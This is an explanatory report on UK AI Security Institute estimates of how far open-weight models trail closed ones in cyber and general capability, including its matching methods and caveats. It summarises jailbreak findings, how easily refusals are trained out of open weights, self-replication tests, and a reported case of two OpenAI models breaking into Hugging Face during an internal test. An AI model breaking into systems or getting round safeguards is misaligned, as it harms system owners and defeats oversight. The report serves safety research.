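# UK AI Security Institute estimates of how far open-weight AI models trail closed ones

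## Open-weight models, closed models and why the lag is measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, estimates by how many months the best openly downloadable models trail the best models that companies keep private. Its first estimate, in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, used other organisations' data and put the gap in general capability at four to eight months. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used AISI's own tests and put the gap in cyber capability (skill at breaking into computer systems) at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In December 2026, after testing a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, AISI judged in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* that the cyber gap had "broadly held".

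### What "open" means

An AI model of the kind AISI tests is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what the model writes in response to a given text. Anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, run and modify. A closed model's weights stay private, so users send text to the developer's servers through an app or a programming interface (API) and get text back. "Open-source" is a stricter term. In the glossary of the December 2025 report, AISI reserves it for models whose parameters, code and training data are all freely available.

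AISI described the gap as one between "open and closed source models" in December 2025, but used the term "open weight" in July 2026. The later term fits better because developers of the strongest downloadable models generally publish the weights but not the training data. The distinction hardly matters for the lag, since people can run a model or strip out its refusals without the training data.

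### AISI and its access to models

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It announced the present name, along with a stronger focus on security risks, in February 2025, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, says a state should do this work because companies' own safety research follows no common standard, and because tests that involve national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

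For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. By the time it published its findings, it had tested more than 30 models, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The findings also inform its dealings with developers, national security agencies and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

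AISI can test an open-weight model once it has downloaded it. To test a closed model, it depends on the developer for API access, in some cases before release or with different safeguards from those on the public version. For example, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests in which the two OpenAI models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. Such access matters for measuring a lag because a model that refuses a hacking task gets the same score as one that cannot do it.

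AISI has no legal power to demand any of this. It relies on the companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026), and it does not seem to want to be a regulator. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. The arrangement came under strain in September 2026, when the White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). By 11 October the Trump administration had reversed its request that developers hold models back, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

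If the request had stood, AISI could still have tested closed models, but only after they went on public sale and probably with their safeguards on. Refusals would then have lowered the closed models' scores and made the lag look shorter than it was.

### What AISI tests

Three areas of AISI's testing concern what models can do in fields that matter for national security.

The cyber tests include short tasks on single skills, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI grades these tasks on four levels by the experience a human would need, from a technically minded novice to a specialist with ten years in the field. The best models completed about 9% of tasks at the second level, called apprentice, in late 2023 and about half two years later. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself.

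AISI asks models more than 280 open-ended questions in each of chemistry and biology, and compares their answers with those of people with PhDs or equivalent experience. It also tests whether models can write workable laboratory instructions and help when an experiment goes wrong. In one study, non-experts who used an AI model to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with people who had only the internet.

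The autonomy tests measure what models can do without human guidance. They cover software engineering, simplified AI research, and the steps a model would need to copy itself onto new machines, such as passing identity checks at a financial service or buying computing power from a cloud provider. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

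None of the three published estimates of the lag uses the chemistry and biology tests. The December 2025 estimate uses outside benchmarks of general skills, and both 2026 estimates cover only cyber. AISI cautioned in July that its cyber result does not support inferences about other capabilities, so none of the three shows how far open-weight models trail in fields such as virology.

### Tokens and time horizons

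Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In English, a token averages roughly three-quarters of a word. Testers cap the number of tokens a model may use in one attempt, because a larger allowance lets it try more approaches when one fails. In the July 2026 comparison, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens (nearly two million words) per attempt on the short cyber tasks and 100 million tokens on the cyber range.

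How much a model can do with a given token allowance depends on its scaffold, the software that lets it run commands and use other tools. With its best scaffold, AISI reached a 25% success rate on one set of cyber tasks using about 13% of the tokens its unoptimised scaffold needed.

The other unit is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert would take, though the model itself may need only minutes for an hour-long task. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour, and generally does better on ten-minute tasks and worse on day-long ones. The method comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. AISI applied it to its own cyber tasks and found that the time horizon of the best models rose from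 under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

### Safeguards, and what happens to them when weights are public

Safeguards are the measures a company takes to stop its model from helping with harmful requests. If a user asks a closed model to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until they pay, the model will probably refuse because the company has trained it to decline such requests. If it complies anyway, a separate monitoring program may catch the answer before the user sees it, and the company may later ban the account.

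Determined people can get past all of this. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system it had tested. The effort required varies a great deal. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known trick that got one leading model to answer questions about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, the same job took more than seven hours and a newly invented attack.

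Most of these defences depend on the developer's control of the servers. A company can block answers and ban accounts only because every request passes through its own system. A downloaded model runs on the user's machine, where the developer can't see how it is used and the user can switch off any filter that came with it. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but they are easy to remove. Researchers have developed training methods meant to resist such tampering, but the AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen training examples could undo current versions of these methods within minutes. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data holds up best, because it leaves much less for an attacker to unlock.

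A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. When somebody finds a new jailbreak for a closed model, the company can fix the weakness for every user at once or withdraw the model. After an open release, the developer can close the official download page and offer a safer replacement. AISI thinks both steps can help, the first by slowing the model's spread and the second by making it obsolete sooner. But existing copies remain, and their owners can pass them on. A developer that keeps a model closed can still change its mind and release it later, but it cannot undo a release.

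### The benefits of open weights

AISI's July 2026 post describes the advantages of open release before the risks, and AISI does not treat open release as a mistake in general. One advantage is privacy. An organisation that hosts a model on its own machines sends no data to the developer, which matters to a hospital with patient records or a law firm with clients' papers. Another is adaptation. A company can retrain a model to suit its own documents or a language the developer neglected, though the same freedom lets an attacker remove the model's refusals.

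Open weights also give stable access. Developers of closed models change and retire them on their own schedule, and a product or an experiment built on one version can stop working as a result. A downloaded copy stays as it is for as long as its owner keeps it. (This is the irreversibility of the previous paragraphs, seen from the side of an honest user.)

Open-weight models are also cheaper to use, because the user pays only for computing. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated the cost of a 100-million-token run on its cyber range at roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The estimate was $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open-weight models in the July comparison. The typical beneficiary of low prices is a small firm or a university department, but attackers benefit as much as anyone else.

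Some safety research is impossible without the weights, and AISI's Model Transparency team relies on them for part of its work. For example, in a study of political persuasion that AISI described in the December 2025 report, researchers tested whether larger models are more persuasive. They gave open models of different sizes identical follow-up training, so that size was the main thing that varied. They could not do the same with closed models, whose developers apply their own follow-up training and do not disclose it. AISI also credits open weights with wider outside scrutiny and a less concentrated market.

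### Why months

A government wants the lag estimated in months because it serves as warning time. The lag runs from the day a closed model first shows a dangerous capability to the day anyone can download a model with the same capability and no lasting safeguards. Defenders have roughly that long to use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The lag therefore limits what AISI calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious actors being able to use it cheaply.

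## How a difference in test scores becomes a number of months

A test gives a model a score, such as the share of tasks it completes. To turn scores into months, an analyst pairs an open-weight model with a closed model that did about as well, then counts the months between their release dates. AISI chose the pairs differently in December 2025 and July 2026.

### Two matching rules

One method starts from the open-weight model and looks back. If the model came out on date D and scored S, then

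lag = D − E,

where E is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S. Call this the backward rule. The analyst yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses exactly this formula, and AISI used a looser version in July 2026. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which gives a lag of four months. Research organisation Epoch AI also looks back in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which puts the best open model of October 2026 where the closed cyber frontier stood six to seven months earlier.

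The other method starts from a closed model and counts the months from its release until an open-weight model matches or exceeds its score. This report calls it the forward rule. In December 2025, AISI applied it to each leading closed model.

The rules can give different answers from the same data. The models and scores in the table below are invented. Months are counted from the release of Closed A, and the last column shows the situation in month 22.

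| Model | Release | Score | Lag by the backward rule | Lag by the forward rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed A | month 0 | 40 | – | 8 months |
| Closed B | month 4 | 55 | – | 10 months |
| Open P | month 8 | 50 | 4 months | – |
| Closed C | month 10 | 70 | – | unmatched after 12 months |
| Open Q | month 14 | 60 | 4 months | – |
| Closed D | month 16 | 85 | – | unmatched after 6 months |

The backward rule compares each open model with the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. Open P, from month 8, has 50 points and is matched with Closed B, from month 4, so the lag is 8 − 4 = 4 months. Open Q, from month 14, has 60 points and is matched with Closed C, from month 10, so the lag is again 4 months.

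By the forward rule, the lag behind Closed A is eight months, because no open model matched its 40 points until Open P in month 8. Open P fell short of Closed B's 55 points, so Closed B stayed ahead until Open Q came out in month 14, ten months after Closed B's release. The average lag is four months by the backward rule and nine by the forward rule.

The two rules give different lags because an open model rarely has exactly the same score as a closed one. Open P, for example, scores between Closed A and Closed B. The backward rule pairs it with the closed model just above it, which is newer, and the forward rule pairs it with the one just below, which is older. If every closed model in the comparison beat all earlier ones, the forward rule always gives the longer lag unless the open model's score equals a closed model's. The difference shrinks when closed models come out every few weeks,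 because their scores are then closer together.

Epoch AI used a third method for its May 2026 estimate. For each day in a period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent day on which no model, open or closed, was better. In the invented data, Open P is the best open model from month 8 to month 14. It beats Closed A, which led the field until month 4. The gap is therefore four months on the day Open P comes out and grows daily to ten months just before Open Q comes out, for an average of seven months. AISI's July 2026 estimate measured the lag on an open model's release date, when the gap is narrowest.

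A defender would most like to know how long it will be before anyone can download a model as good as today's best closed one. Nobody can measure that until it happens. The backward rule can be applied on the day an open model comes out, but the result is about closed models that are already months old.

### Ties and near misses

An analyst also has to decide how close two scores must be to count as a match. In December 2025 AISI required the open model's score to equal or exceed the closed model's. In July 2026 it accepted "comparable" performance, without giving a numerical margin.

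Allowing some margin makes sense because scores are noisy, and under a strict rule a single point can change the lag by months. If Open P had scored 55, it would have tied with Closed B and had a lag of four months. If it had scored 56, it would have outscored every other model, open or closed, and had no lag.

But a margin can also make the lag look shorter. Epoch AI randomly redraws its benchmark data many times and recalculates both models' ratings each time. It counts the open model as caught up if that model is ahead in at least 5% of the redraws, even if it loses in 90% of them. With this margin, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for early 2026. The estimate rose to six months when the open model's rating had to be strictly higher.

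The same kind of margin can reduce the gap to zero for a while. In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B on par with the best closed model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Llama scored about two points lower. By that measure, there was no gap for about seven weeks in 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

### Closed models that no open model has matched

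In month 22 of the invented example, Closed C and Closed D have no finished lag. An analyst who averages only the finished lags, eight months for Closed A and ten for Closed B, gets nine months. But Closed C has already gone twelve months without a match, so when an open model catches up with it, the average for the three models will be at least ten months and could be much higher.

Leaving out unmatched models makes the average too short because those models have the longest waits. The bias is worst for recent releases. A closed model released three months ago counts toward the average only if an open model has already matched it, so a lead that will last a year is not yet counted. When patients are still alive at the end of a trial, medical statisticians treat the time survived so far as a minimum. An analyst can likewise record Closed C's lag as "at least twelve months".

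AISI's December 2025 charts use dotted lines, with no number of months, to mark the leading closed models that no open model had matched by the third quarter of that year. For models that had been matched, the lags in one chart range from 0.9 to 21.5 months, so one slow match can change an average a good deal.

The backward rule has no unfinished lags, since the closed model it uses for comparison is already out. Its weakness is that once one closed model has reached the open model's score, later and stronger closed models do not affect the result. In July 2026 the strongest closed models in AISI's cyber tests were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both of which AISI had reported on that spring. No open model had matched either. AISI's estimate of four to seven months would have been the same whether an open model was about to catch up with them or was still two years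 away. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in capability made by these two closed models.

### Which date counts

A closed model can have several dates. The table behind Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis lists two for OpenAI's o3, 20 December 2024 for its publication and 16 April 2025 for the release of the version that Epoch AI rated. An open model that matched o3 would trail it by nearly four months more if the analyst counted from the earlier date, and some estimates of the entire lag are about that long.

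For misuse, the date that matters for an open-weight model is the release of its weights, which can come after the launch, though often not long after. The joint evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives 16 July 2026 as the model's release date and 27 July as the deadline for releasing its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Eleven days hardly change a lag of several months, but a developer could offer a model only through an API for much longer before releasing the weights.

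Developers often update a model without changing its name, which is another complication. Epoch AI's table lists the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 as published on 20 January 2025 and an updated version as released on 28 May. Combining the May score with the January date would make the lag four months too short. The same mistake with a closed model would make the lag too long. In its December 2025 report, AISI charted its own test results by each model's first release date, even where it had tested a later version, and warned that it might therefore be underestimating the pace of improvement.

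The frontier can also advance without any release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that AISI received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a cyber range called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. An analyst who tracked only model names and launch dates would have missed this improvement.

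### Models outside the public data

Some closed models are available only to selected organisations. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a group that included Apple, Amazon and JPMorgan, according to *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense* (2026). Other models stay inside the company that built them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the data-sharing platform Hugging Face during an internal test. ORF Middle East, a think tank, reports that one of them was more capable than OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

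Unreleased closed models make the lag look shorter in public data than it is. Suppose the developer of Closed B had been running a 55-point model in-house since month 1. Open P would then trail the best existing closed model by seven months, although the public data would still show four. Epoch AI gives two reasons why its own figures may understate the gap. It can rate only models with enough public test results, which leaves out unreleased ones, and open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. AISI is better placed because developers give it some models before release, but it can't test a model that a company keeps to itself.

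Whether to count such models depends on what the lag is used for. A comparison of laboratories' abilities should measure the lag from the day a capability first existed anywhere, but an estimate of how long defenders have to prepare should start from the day they could use it, which varies by defender. According to ORF Middle East, a few hundred organisations are approved to use the most cyber-capable American models. A bank with approval has the full lag to repair its systems, while a hospital without it has less time, and may have none if an equally capable open model appears before the closed one goes on general sale.

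### Which models and which test

The result also depends on which models the analyst compares. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed models are American, but comparing China with the US is different from comparing open models with closed ones. American companies have also published weights, as Meta did with Llama, and some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. On its own index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, while open models trailed the overall frontier by about three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

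The estimated lag comes out too short if the test data omit the closed model that first reached a given score, and too long if they omit a strong open model. In October 2025, Epoch AI thought its estimate of the current gap was probably too large because it did not yet have enough results to rate two recent open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2.

The same open model can have a different lag on different tests. On the Intelligence Index, a set of general benchmarks from the company Artificial Analysis, yaroslavvb matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 and gets a lag of 3.4 months. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, about six months before GLM-5.2. Both results may be right, because a model can be close to the frontier in some skills and further behind in others. A lag in months is therefore hard to interpret without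 knowing which test was used.

### From months to capability

A lag in months measures how much earlier a closed model reached the same score, not how much better the best closed model is now. On a chart of scores against dates, the lag is the horizontal distance between the closed and open curves, and the difference in capability is the vertical distance. yaroslavvb illustrates this with GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Intelligence Index. A closed model had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by the time GLM-5.2 was released, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60.

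It is hard to say what nine index points are worth in practice. Time horizons are easier to interpret, because they measure the length of task a model can complete. Suppose the closed frontier's time horizon doubles every T months and the open frontier follows the same curve L months later. In those L months the closed frontier has gone through L/T doublings, so

closed time horizon ÷ open time horizon = 2^(L/T).

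If the lag equals the doubling time, the closed model can handle tasks twice as long as the open-weight model can, or four times as long if the lag is two doubling times.

For cyber tasks, AISI estimates that the lag (L) was six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026, with midpoints of 8 and 5.5. It estimated the doubling time (T) at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any one model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. With L = 8 and T = 8, the ratio is 2.0. With L = 5.5 and T rounded to 5, it is about 2.1. The lag has fallen by almost a third, but the closed model's advantage in task length is as large as before because each month of lag corresponds to a larger difference in task length when progress is faster.

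This is an illustration, and AISI has published no such ratio. The result is sensitive to the lag. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a four-month lag gives a ratio of 1.8 and a seven-month lag gives 2.8. It also depends on the doubling time used for 2025. AISI's February estimate covers the period since late 2024, which includes nearly all of 2025. If the doubling time was 4.7 months throughout, the ratio fell from about 3.3 to 2.3, and the open models gained ground. A shorter lag can therefore leave the capability ratio unchanged only if progress sped up between the two measurements.

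In an outside study reported by The Decoder, Lyptus Research tested models on 291 offensive cyber tasks and found that time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models lagged closed ones by about 5.7 months. With these figures, the formula gives a ratio of 2 between the time horizons of closed and open models. In the same study, raising the token limit from two million to ten million increased the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 hours to 10.5, a larger factor than the one separating closed and open models. A ratio between two models is therefore meaningful only if both had the same token limit.

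The formula also assumes smooth growth, but in the spring of 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rose well above both of AISI's trends. Under AISI's usual cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six. The longest task would take an expert twelve hours, so AISI could not tell from these tests where either model would begin to fail. Without an upper limit on the closed models' time horizons, nobody can calculate how many times longer they were than the best open model's.

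## The December 2025 estimate of four to eight months for general capability

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 18 December 2025, estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months in general capability. AISI based most of the report on its own testing, but the section on open models gives this estimate "according to external data". The four-month figure comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the eight-month figure from METR's time horizons. The two sources measure different skills, so the range is not a margin of error.

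### The four-month figure

AISI used version 2.2 of the index, a weighted average of scores on eight benchmarks. Going by the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* and the test list in its *State of AI Q3 2025* (2025), three of the eight test knowledge and reasoning. MMLU-Pro has ten-option multiple-choice questions on many subjects, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many fields. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for school students. LiveCodeBench and SciCode test programming, IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions, and AA-LCR tests reasoning over long documents.

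A model generally gets credit only if its first answer is right, and Artificial Analysis averages the results when it asks a question several times. None of the eight tests requires the model to work through a long task with tools. Version 3.0, which replaced version 2.2 on 2 September 2025, added two that do.

AISI's chart of index scores follows the forward rule. It labels each matched pair of models with the gap in months and uses dotted lines for closed models that are still unmatched. The labels include 18.2, 13.7, 7.5, 4.3 and 5.7 months. AISI did not name the models, but release dates suggest which ones they are. The 18.2-month label fits the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, and the 4.3-month label fits the gap between OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

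AISI does not explain how it got from these labels to "around 4 months". The closest label is 4.3, and the 5.7 appears to belong to a later pair. If so, the lower end of AISI's range is the lag as of January 2025, and the most recent completed lag on the index was nearly six months.

Nobody can update the figure on the same test, because Artificial Analysis has since dropped all eight benchmarks from the index, though it still uses a selection of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. In January 2026, it first removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, which AI companies had long cited in their marketing, according to VentureBeat. By then, the best models were scoring about 90% on MMLU-Pro. When scores are that close to the maximum, a trailing model can match the leading model's score even if the leading model is still clearly more capable.

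### The eight-month figure

METR's original set has 170 tasks, described by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Most of them come from three collections:

- HCAST supplies 97 software tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. In a nine-minute example, the model has to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation.
- RE-Bench supplies seven problems in machine-learning research, each rated at eight hours.
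- SWAA supplies 66 single steps of one to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script.

METR timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. It then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The model therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task with t = h, which is the definition of the horizon.

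AISI's chart of these horizons works like the one for the index, and data METR published in June 2025 reproduce most of the chart's labels. In the table below, the first lag column uses the 50% horizon, as AISI did, and the last column uses METR's 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five.

| Closed model | Release | 50% horizon | First open model to match it | Lag at 50% | Lag at 80% |
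|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 21.5 months | 21.5 months |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.6 min | DeepSeek-V3 | 13.7 months | 13.7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.2 min | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2 months | 6.2 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22.1 min | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months | 6.3 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 29.0 min | DeepSeek-R1, updated May 2025 | 7.2 months | 5.0 months |
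| o1 | December 2024 | 39.2 min | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 8.0 months | – |

The table shows the open models that match at 50%. At 80%, the first match for both o1-preview and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet is DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3. The pairing of o1 with gpt-oss-120b is based only on dates, because METR tested gpt-oss-120b after June, but those dates fit the headline figure of eight months exactly. If the pairing is right, that figure is the time OpenAI took to release an open-weight model as good as its own earlier closed one.

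Three more labels, of 0.9, 4.6 and 6.2 months, are on dotted arrows that end in the third quarter of 2025. They are consistent with how long GPT-5, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, respectively, had gone without an open-weight match by early September. Since these lags were still growing, the shortest completed lag on the chart is 4.3 months.

Several of the finished lags depend on tiny differences. Qwen2.5-72B fell short of GPT-4's horizon by 12 seconds. If it had matched, the first lag in the table would be 18.2 months, the same as on the index. DeepSeek-R1 missed the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet by two minutes, and a match would have cut that lag from 7.2 months to 3.0. METR's 95% interval for R1 runs from 14 to 51 minutes, so a two-minute difference is well within the noise. That is true even though the ranking is somewhat firmer than such intervals suggest. As Kwa and colleagues point out, all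 models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises every horizon together.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analyses a later version of METR's data and gives another reason for caution. It estimates how hard tasks of each length are for AI models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and finds that difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes. All but one of the closed models in the table have time horizons in that range. These models may therefore have differed less in ability than their horizons suggest, and a modest improvement could carry an open model past several of them at once. DeepSeek-V3 passed three of them on the day it came out.

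### Why AISI calls eight months an upper bound

AISI calls the eight months an upper bound but gives no reason. The most likely reason is that METR does not test every model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against treating it as a complete record, and its list of updates shows no new open model between the DeepSeek and Qwen results of June 2025 and gpt-oss-120b in August. If an untested open model had reached o1's level in the meantime, the true lag would be shorter.

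METR's limited effort to get the best out of the open models may also have lengthened the measured lag. It spent about one working day on each of the DeepSeek and Qwen models, less than on some earlier models, and thought better scaffolds might exist.

The eight-month upper bound applies only to the pair of models it was measured on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and no open model had yet matched it in AISI's data. If none did so before late October, open models trailed it by more than eight months.

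### Two explanations for the difference

AISI offers two hypotheses for why the index gives a shorter lag than METR's tasks. Developers trailing the leaders may tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, which would raise their scores on the index. Or open models may have more trouble than closed ones with long tasks that require planning and tool use.

The two data sets cannot separate these hypotheses, because the index used short and mostly public tests while METR's tasks are longer and many are private. A better experiment would vary task length and privacy separately. If tuning is the cause, open models should fall further behind on new, private questions, even short ones. If long tasks are the cause, the lag should grow with task length among tests that are all public or all private.

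AISI's July 2026 cyber results come close to the second comparison. AISI built both tests, and GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but almost seven behind on a long simulated attack. This favours the long-task hypothesis, although AISI treats the larger figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. AISI also could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going.

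The evidence for tuning is thinner. The cyber gap of six to ten months in 2025 was wider than the gap on the index, which would be expected if developers had tuned for public benchmarks, but open models may also be weaker at cyber than at school mathematics. The DeepSeek results also count against tuning as a general explanation. The charts share labels of 13.7 and 4.3 months, which fit the same pairs of models, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 seem to have done no better on the well-known benchmarks than on METR's tasks. However, the data include so few open models that a lag can take only a few values, so some of the agreement could be chance.

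If gpt-oss-120b did set the eight-month figure, a hypothesis about developers behind the leaders doesn't explain it well, since OpenAI was one of the leaders. The difference between the four-month and eight-month figures may be partly due to timing. The two figures seem to come from matches about seven months apart, and on both charts the lag was longer at the later date.

### Whether the gap was still narrowing

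The executive summary of the December report says that the gap "has narrowed over the last two years". The section on open models says, more cautiously, that the gap narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, that its size since then depends on the evaluation used, and that its future course is uncertain.

Both accounts fit the charts. The lag was four to eight months, much shorter than the 18 to 21 months behind GPT-4 two years earlier. But the narrowing seems to have ended with DeepSeek-R1, when both charts show a lag of 4.3 months. The next lags to close were 5.7 months on the index, and 7.2 and then 8.0 months on METR's tasks.

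METR's separate reports on DeepSeek are consistent with this estimate. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed R1 roughly level with the frontier of September 2024, about four months before R1's release. In June 2025 METR judged DeepSeek's mid-2025 models similar to frontier models from late 2024, which implies a somewhat longer lag.

However, the evidence that the gap widened again is weak. Between o1-preview and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lag falls from 6.3 months to 5.0 at METR's 80% success rate but rises from 4.3 to 7.2 at 50%. The data support a large fall in the lag up to January 2025 and no clear direction after it. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) summarised the finding without this qualification, describing open-source models as "catching up".

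### What AISI's own tests found about open models

One chart in the December report compares open and closed models on AISI's own tests of self-replication, a dangerous capability. AISI used 11 of the 20 evaluations in its RepliBench suite, which cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new hardware and keeping it running there.

In early 2023, the best model succeeded at AISI's self-replication tests less than 5% of the time. By the second quarter of 2025, two models had passed 60%, both of which AISI identifies as closed. AISI marks open and closed models separately on its chart but doesn't calculate a lag between them. The tests are simplified, and AISI thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions.

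AISI also reported that its experts needed about 20 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model and five hours for a well-defended closed one. Some closed models were nearly as easy to jailbreak, including one that took 30 minutes, so closed weights alone did not guarantee strong safeguards.

An estimate of the general lag can be wrong for a particular skill. In the persuasion experiments, researchers trained smaller open models specifically to persuade, and these could rival larger and more expensive models. Someone with a model's weights can therefore narrow the gap in one skill through training, without waiting for a better open model.

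### What could change the gap

The three influences AISI names on the future gap include the computing power and data needed to train a frontier model. If these requirements rise, fewer developers can afford to follow. Another influence is how easily the developers of leading open models can get computing power, which depends on their money and access to chips.

The last factor is whether those developers keep publishing their weights. If a company caught up with the closed frontier but kept its best model private, the measured lag would grow even though the company's technical ability had not fallen. A closed developer can also release weights, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019.

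## The July 2026 estimate of four to seven months for cyber capability

The July 2026 estimate by the AI Security Institute (AISI) covers two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro from April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released. AISI tested both models on its narrow cyber tasks and its cyber ranges.

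### Narrow cyber tasks

AISI has 96 narrow tasks. For this comparison it used 70 of them, so that it could set the results beside older ones.

| Level | Human experience the tasks call for | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | a technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

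Each task is a self-contained puzzle in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a system. It proves success by retrieving a "flag", a short piece of text that it can reach only by breaking in. The tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws in software, attacking websites, breaking encryption, and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Every model got five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each, and its score was its average success rate.

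GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February 2026. AISI estimates the lag at four months, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, puts it at 4.3 months behind Opus 4.6. AISI matched V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and estimates a lag of five months.

An average over these 70 tasks is a poor measure of expert-level ability, because the two easier levels supply 61% of the score and the expert tasks only 11%. A closed model could be far better at the hardest tasks and still have only a slightly higher average. AISI also compared the models at each level and found that GLM-5.2 kept up with its closed counterparts on all four.

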